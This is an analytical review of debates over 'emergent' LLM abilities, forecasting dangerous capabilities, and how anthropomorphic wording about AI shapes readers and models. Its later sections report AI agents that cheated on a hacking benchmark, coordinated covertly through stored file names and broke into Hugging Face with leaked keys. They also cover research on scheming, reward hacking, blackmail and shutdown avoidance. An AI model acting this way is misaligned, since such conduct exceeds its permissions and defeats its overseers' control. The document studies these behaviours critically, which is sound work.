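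That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. A bath doesn't overflow until the water reaches the rim, but we can predict when it will by measuring how fast the water is rising. Broad expected unpredictability because he believed in extra laws of nature, but Wei and colleagues proposed no such laws for language models. To find out whether an ability is predictable, researchers have to try to predict it.

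### Three meanings

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions in use, some of them collected by Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni. Three meanings cause most of the confusion:

- **Not designed in.** Nobody explicitly trained the model to do this.
- **Not predictable from smaller systems.** Tests of smaller models gave no sign of it.
- **Sudden.** The ability goes from absent to present over a short range of sizes or training steps.

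An ability can be emergent in one of these senses and not in the others. Water freezes suddenly but at a predictable temperature. Wei and colleagues mention tests on which general-purpose models overtook specialised systems while improving smoothly and predictably. Evidence that developers didn't design an ability into a model therefore doesn't show that it appeared without warning.

### The evidence from 2022

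Researchers already knew that a model's average loss falls predictably as the model grows, but its gains on particular tasks surprised them. On three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80%, according to survey figures cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025).

Wei and colleagues give a better example of a failed prediction. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a broadly similar design but about eight times as much training computation.

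Wei and colleagues also pointed out that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, performed close to chance. Training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion weights or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and a different training method produced a model with 1.3 billion that human raters preferred to much larger ones.

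Wei and colleagues suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might be hiding gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answer rose with scale while their scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long written answer.

### Ten tokens in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If each token has a chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right is

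exact match = pᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact matches | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 makes 40% fewer mistakes, but its score for getting long answers entirely right barely moves. Most of the rise in that score comes later, so steady progress looks like a jump. Errors in real answers are not independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic fell with answer length roughly as it would if they were. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead, the same outputs showed smooth improvement.

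Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and will seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that all the GPT-3 models they tested, including the smallest, scored above chance.

Their reply also covers multiple-choice tests, where a model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

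They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice score, and at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. They also made an image classifier that improved smoothly appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting it as correct only if it got every image in a set right.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have any. They couldn't test several of the models in the dispute, including PaLM, because these weren't publicly available. Rescoring old results is also easier than predicting new ones. Wei and colleagues had noted that they couldn't use the smooth improvement in probabilities to predict the model size at which scores would rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the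 right choice, such as when a single wrong digit makes a bill incorrect.

### What survives the reply

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump in performance persists when researchers change the metric, change the prompts, or separate easy questions from hard ones. A claim of emergence is stronger still if they also find a new mechanism inside the model.

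Some jumps pass the first check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models performed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened whatever the model's size or the amount of training text, and even with continuous metrics. If random guessing counts as zero, the pattern is

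score = f(L) if L < η, otherwise 0

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. The ability should therefore appear when

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This explains why an ability can seem to depend on size when it depends on loss. It also shows why it is hard to forecast when an ability will appear. If α is 0.3, halving the gap between η and L∞ makes the required model about ten times as large, so a small error in the estimated threshold can cause a large error in the predicted model size.

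*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that had to recall sequences seen earlier. Larger models learned each part of the task from fewer examples, but models of all sizes learned one part at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly more than 0.1. In a second comparison, the smallest model changed at a somewhat higher loss than the rest.

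There is also evidence that networks can change suddenly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the word length and vocabulary range of a model's output, shifted abruptly at the same time. A scoring threshold can't easily explain these shifts. But the experiments followed single small models through training, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so a jump during training is not direct evidence of a jump between model sizes.

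### A stricter definition

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who work on complex systems, object that a surprising jump in a score, even a real one, is not enough to count as emergence. For them, a system has emergent properties only if a simpler, higher-level description can predict its behaviour, and those properties need not appear suddenly. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule.

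Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

1. Adding more components produces a new internal organisation.
2. The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and needs a new description afterwards.
3. The system uses compressed representations of its data.
4. It discovers new basic elements from which it can build other representations.
5. Abilities it gained on one task help it with different ones.

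They also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. Water is a knowledge-out system, made of simple, identical molecules whose interactions produce the complexity of a wave. A language model is a knowledge-in system. Training adjusts each of its weights individually, using an enormous amount of human writing, so it may simply have put a new ability in. A program that doesn't work until a programmer adds the last missing loop also improves suddenly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

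One of Krakauer and colleagues' better candidates for emergence involves no increase in model size. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about this example, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

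They conclude that "learning", "inference" and "compression" describe most of what people call emergence in language models. In effect, they apply the rename test. "Larger models learned to add" describes the same scores as "addition emerged", without suggesting that the ability came from nowhere. But their definition doesn't settle the most important question for safety, which is whether developers can tell in advance that a model will have a dangerous ability. If a new model can write working malware and the previous one couldn't, its developer needs a warning whether or not the network has a compact higher-level description.

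### Threat models that rely on a jump

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual worry, that a model which suddenly and unexpectedly gains a dangerous skill is much harder to contain than one that develops predictably. The 2023 reply supports less reassurance than Schaeffer offered in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, when he suggested that people could perhaps set this worry aside.

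The threat model can be described without the word "emergent". Developers test a model and find that it can't do some dangerous task. They then train a stronger model that can, and release it before they notice the ability or before their safeguards are ready. For this to happen, the tests must fail to predict the ability, but the ability doesn't have to appear suddenly.

The arithmetic of exact match also applies to harmful tasks. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. As the model's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 35% to 90%. At 50% reliability per step, the attack works about once in a thousand attempts, and a short test would probably record no successes. But an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 62% chance of at least one success. Evaluators get early warning from smooth progress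 only if they measure each step separately or run enough trials to detect rare successes.

Gaps between model sizes can also make users experience smooth progress as a jump. The addition results included no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so users of the larger model would have seen a large improvement all at once, whether or not accuracy rises smoothly between those sizes.

A genuine threshold would be worse, because developers would get no warning from partial successes. The results on loss thresholds make this a reasonable concern for particular abilities. They give much less support to forecasts of a jump across many fields at once. Those forecasts would need evidence that many abilities share a threshold.

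### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Researchers have made some progress in forecasting new abilities, mostly over small increases in scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a method that Snell and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained small models specifically on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. From the pattern, they could predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. This gives useful warning, but over a smaller range than GPT-3's step from 13 to 175 billion weights, which took about 13 times as much computation.

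The review also cites work from 2025 on directly forecasting dangerous behaviours, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. Overall trends such as METR's time horizons are less useful here, because developers can't use an average over many tasks to predict when a model will first be able to do a particular dangerous task.

The clearest test of whether sudden means unpredictable comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). It concerns induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came next. They tend to form abruptly while the loss declines smoothly. The researchers used an earlier change inside the network to forecast when this would happen in each training run, and fixed their method before a blind test, which it passed. They also ran 18 trainings in which they had blocked the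 ability from forming, and got no false alarms. (With only 18 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.)

So an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Induction heads are an easy case, however, because researchers already knew what mechanism to look for. Planning a cyberattack probably depends on many mechanisms, and researchers can't monitor a precursor until they have identified it. The review of developmental interpretability expresses hope that future research will find loss thresholds for broad abilities such as strategic planning.

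In the term "emergent misalignment", "emergent" means only "not designed in". In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which nobody had trained them to do. The name doesn't imply that the behaviour appears suddenly or only above a certain model size. The behaviour isn't always unpredictable, either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can use "persona features", internal patterns linked to the kind of character a model is imitating, to predict whether a newly trained model will behave this way.

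## Experiments on how wording affects readers, researchers and models

Most of the evidence so far that a name changed what people did has come from papers, interviews and memories. Experiments can test the effect more directly by randomly assigning readers to versions of a text that differ by one word. Researchers can also change the text a language model learns from and see whether the model behaves differently.

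### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what to do about either a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent it from spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it, then kill or cage it. They then gave other people a short text about rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. In one experiment, the two versions of the text differed by a single word. Among readers who saw crime described as a beast, 71% proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54% of those who saw it described as a virus.

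That is a net difference of about one reader in six. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers also found an effect when people chose from a list of measures instead of proposing their own. Very few of those people thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision.

The first experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had raised support for enforcement or "virus" had lowered it. The text also contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which suit an infection as well as an attack. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that added a version without the main metaphor and versions without the supporting metaphors. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before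 showing them the text. They found no difference between the effects of "beast" and "virus". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted, so researchers needed up-to-date norms to interpret people's answers. With new norms, they again found an effect in two experiments. The defence is reasonable, but an effect that depends on such adjustments is probably modest. The readers also knew nothing about the city of Addison except what they had read in the text. An engineer choosing a training method can look at error rates, so we can't assume that a metaphor would influence the engineer as much.

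### Human-like descriptions of AI

Experiments on descriptions of AI have also had mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI systems, written in either human-like or plainer language. The human-like language included biological metaphors as well as words for thinking, acting and communicating. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. The combination of product type and metaphor type seemed to matter more than human-like language in general.

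Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated its information as more accurate and less risky when it used "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Giving the chatbot a voice as well as text raised accuracy ratings more generally.

Wording may have a weak effect partly because people attribute minds to things with little prompting from words. Freire and colleagues point to a classic animation of moving triangles and circles by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which viewers described as a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. A chatbot's fluent answers give users far more cues that suggest a mind. Freire and colleagues also suggest that ordinary grammar contributes, because "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker.

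In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) still advise writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, assign agency to those people, and avoid flattering metaphors about cognition. They admit that the resulting text can be long and clunky. Both worked on the 2024 experiment, which gives little reason to expect such rewriting to generally reduce the public's trust in AI. The rewriting could still help readers see who is responsible for a system, which the experiment didn't measure.

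### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms that describe models as if they were human were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They also identified five assumptions behind these terms that may limit the field, including that a model must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are suitable for models.

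Such assumptions could add a requirement that nobody has justified, as the all-or-none neuron did. But counting words can't show that the words caused the assumptions. There are also practical reasons for both choices. Developers can read reasoning written in English, and tests made for people already exist and come with human scores for comparison.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a more specific complaint about research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn language. The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned signs from her trainers, once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Some people concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird, and no one could tell which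 from a single episode.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim often copied signs his teacher had just made, and that Nim's longer sequences added little new information. Terrace published these findings in 1979, and they did much to discredit research on ape language.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. They argue that it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes results in words that assume the model had the intention in dispute. A researcher who reports that a model "pretended" to agree, for instance, has assumed that it was not confused or following a cue in the prompt. McDermott made the same complaint about program names.

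Some of these experiments do have controls, which partly answers the criticism. Anthropic, for example, ran versions of its blackmail scenario without a threat or a conflict of goals. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote Palisade's shutdown instructions to test a simpler explanation of Gemini's behavior, roughly as Terrace did with recordings of Nim. The comparison with apes is therefore more useful for judging individual studies than for judging all of them together.

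People cared about Washoe's signs because of what they might reveal about her mind, so the anecdote lost most of its value if she hadn't meant "swan". By contrast, if a model copies a company's confidential files to another company, the leak harms the first company whatever the model meant. One well-documented case can show that a system is able to do harm, but not how often it will happen or why, which a developer needs to know to prevent it. Summerfield and colleagues want the research to continue, and their recommendations are meant to make it more rigorous.

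### Training on stories about bad AI

Language models learn from human writing, including novels about murderous computers and essays about why AI might deceive us. If a model has learned from these texts that AIs scheme, it may be more likely to scheme once developers have trained it to play the part of an AI assistant. A metaphor about AI could therefore help produce the behaviour it describes, whereas a metaphor about crime in Addison could affect crime only by influencing its readers.

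Anthropic researchers tested a version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to generate two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as often exploiting flaws in its scoring and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set included demonstrations to copy. Further training on the first set, but not the second, made models more inclined to chase rewards in unintended ways. Ordinary training as an assistant afterwards removed the most severe behaviour, though some milder effects remained.

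Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models select misaligned behaviour more often. Extra documents about aligned AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

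The fall from 45% to 9% is large, but the models were small by current standards, and the researchers deliberately added the documents at a higher concentration than usual. The results also don't support keeping quiet about dangerous AI, because developers can add accounts of good behaviour without deleting the warnings, which a model may need to recognise a problem.

Both experiments changed what the documents reported about AI, so they also don't show how much the borrowed words matter. "The AI has a drive to survive" may or may not do more damage than "the AI avoided shutdown because shutdown would stop it finishing its task". Researchers could test this by writing the same incidents in both vocabularies and training otherwise identical models on each set.

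### Three civilizations on a shared drive

A real incident led people to argue about these words in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill whose designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Cheung writes in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* that developers had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One noticed that agents could leave each other messages in the names of stored files, and asked for help. About 1,200 joined the resulting message board, and agents went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

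On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account that described three successive AI "civilizations" and compared two agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. It said agents had become "giddy with excitement" and had died for the group. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected in a post the next day, which Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth wrote that the agents felt and wanted nothing, and could not die because they had never been alive. He thought such language would distract people from OpenAI's weak safeguards, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

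Several critics shared the worry about safeguards. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, blamed a race between laboratories in which security gets in the way. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, added that "lab" is also misleading because it makes a commercial company sound neutral. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argued that talk of "rogue" agents and "breakouts" misdirects both regulation and public concern.

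In June, before the incident became public, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby made a broader objection of this kind with Shoemaker and Recht in *Reify This* (2026). They accused researchers who study models' internals of reification, which means treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete things. The word "civilization" is open to the same charge because it presents a pattern of messages as an entity that can rise and fall.

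The rename test separates some of Patel's words from others:

| Human term | Plainer description | What the human term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization | Agents sharing a message board | A culture with a history |
| Desperately wanted | Kept trying after many failures | A feeling |
| Died | Stopped running | A life that ended |
| Sacrificed itself | Gave up its own run to help others | A motive |

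The break-in is just as serious when described in the second column's plainer terms, which also make some of the remedies easier to see. In a post that Marcus reprints, the investor Jared Kubin pointed out that OpenAI had let thousands of agents write to a shared directory and that the agents had found working Hugging Face keys in public code.

Kubin's description is also incomplete, because a shared directory explains how the agents could communicate but not why they used it to recruit each other and hand out assignments. Seth says that agents simply follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". This is another metaphor, and it fits poorly here because nobody wrote code telling the agents to set up a message board. Their behaviour came from trained weights and from what they found in their surroundings.

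Patel replied in an addendum that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that the behaviour made no sense without the language of intention. Gizmodo notes that the agents wrote of a "collective", a "swarm" and "sacrifice". These words are weak evidence of feeling, because models learn to write from people. The title of Shalizi and Farrell (2026), *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, fits the training experiments better than either water or Alexander does. The agents' vocabulary may still matter, since an agent that reads a message about sacrifice can act on it.

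Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that even two philosophers at the same company, Google DeepMind, disagreed about describing AI in human terms. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide". Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", arguing that people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are.

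### When "wants" is a useful word

The best philosophical support for Shevlin's side comes from Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. To predict a chess program's next move, we could in principle calculate the state of every circuit or study the code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified if doing so reliably predicts what the system does. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) gives the example of a bird that we expect to fly away because we think it knows a cat is coming and is afraid.

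The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "want" in a similar way when he discusses whether AI might kill us. Cheung summarises his argument as

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

where W stands for AI having wants, K for killing us being one of them, and A for AI being able to do it. Gowers puts P(W) at almost 100%, because by "want" he means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". By that definition the ExploitGym agents clearly wanted to pass their test. But accepting this tells us nothing about K, and readers who hear ordinary human desire in the word may think that more of the argument is settled than Gowers has shown.

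Seth's list of objections combines two kinds of attribution. A survey of 2,040 people, cited by So and colleagues, found that people judge whether something has a mind mainly by its capacity to act (agency) and its capacity to feel (experience). "Wanted" and "figured out" can describe agency alone, and Dennett's test can justify them. "Giddy" and "felt like a week" describe experience, and Seth is right that the agents' behaviour gave Patel no good reason to use them.

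Banning the first kind along with the second would rule out some useful comparisons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with Patel's research, said in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that earlier models had cheated like students looking at an answer sheet, while the new behaviour was more like a whole class secretly planning to break into the teacher's office and change the answers. A security team with that comparison in mind would check whether its agents can communicate with one another, which a team thinking only of separate programs with faulty permissions might not do.

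Comparing agents to humans can also mislead. Cheung points out that someone might expect an agent not to go to such lengths for a stupid test, because no human would. The agents did, and we can learn more about why from their training than from what we know about students.

Goedecke claims in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than the alternative. Researchers could test this by asking two groups to forecast what agents will do in new situations, one reasoning about wants and beliefs and the other about training and instructions, and then scoring the forecasts. They could also test "sacrifice". During the dispute, people argued about whether the agents had really given themselves up for the swarm or were going to fail anyway and had nothing to lose. Seth answered that it was neither, because the agents aren't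 conscious. Whether or not they are conscious, an experimenter can give some agents a task they can finish and others a task they can't, offer both a way to help the group that lowers their own score, and count how many take it.
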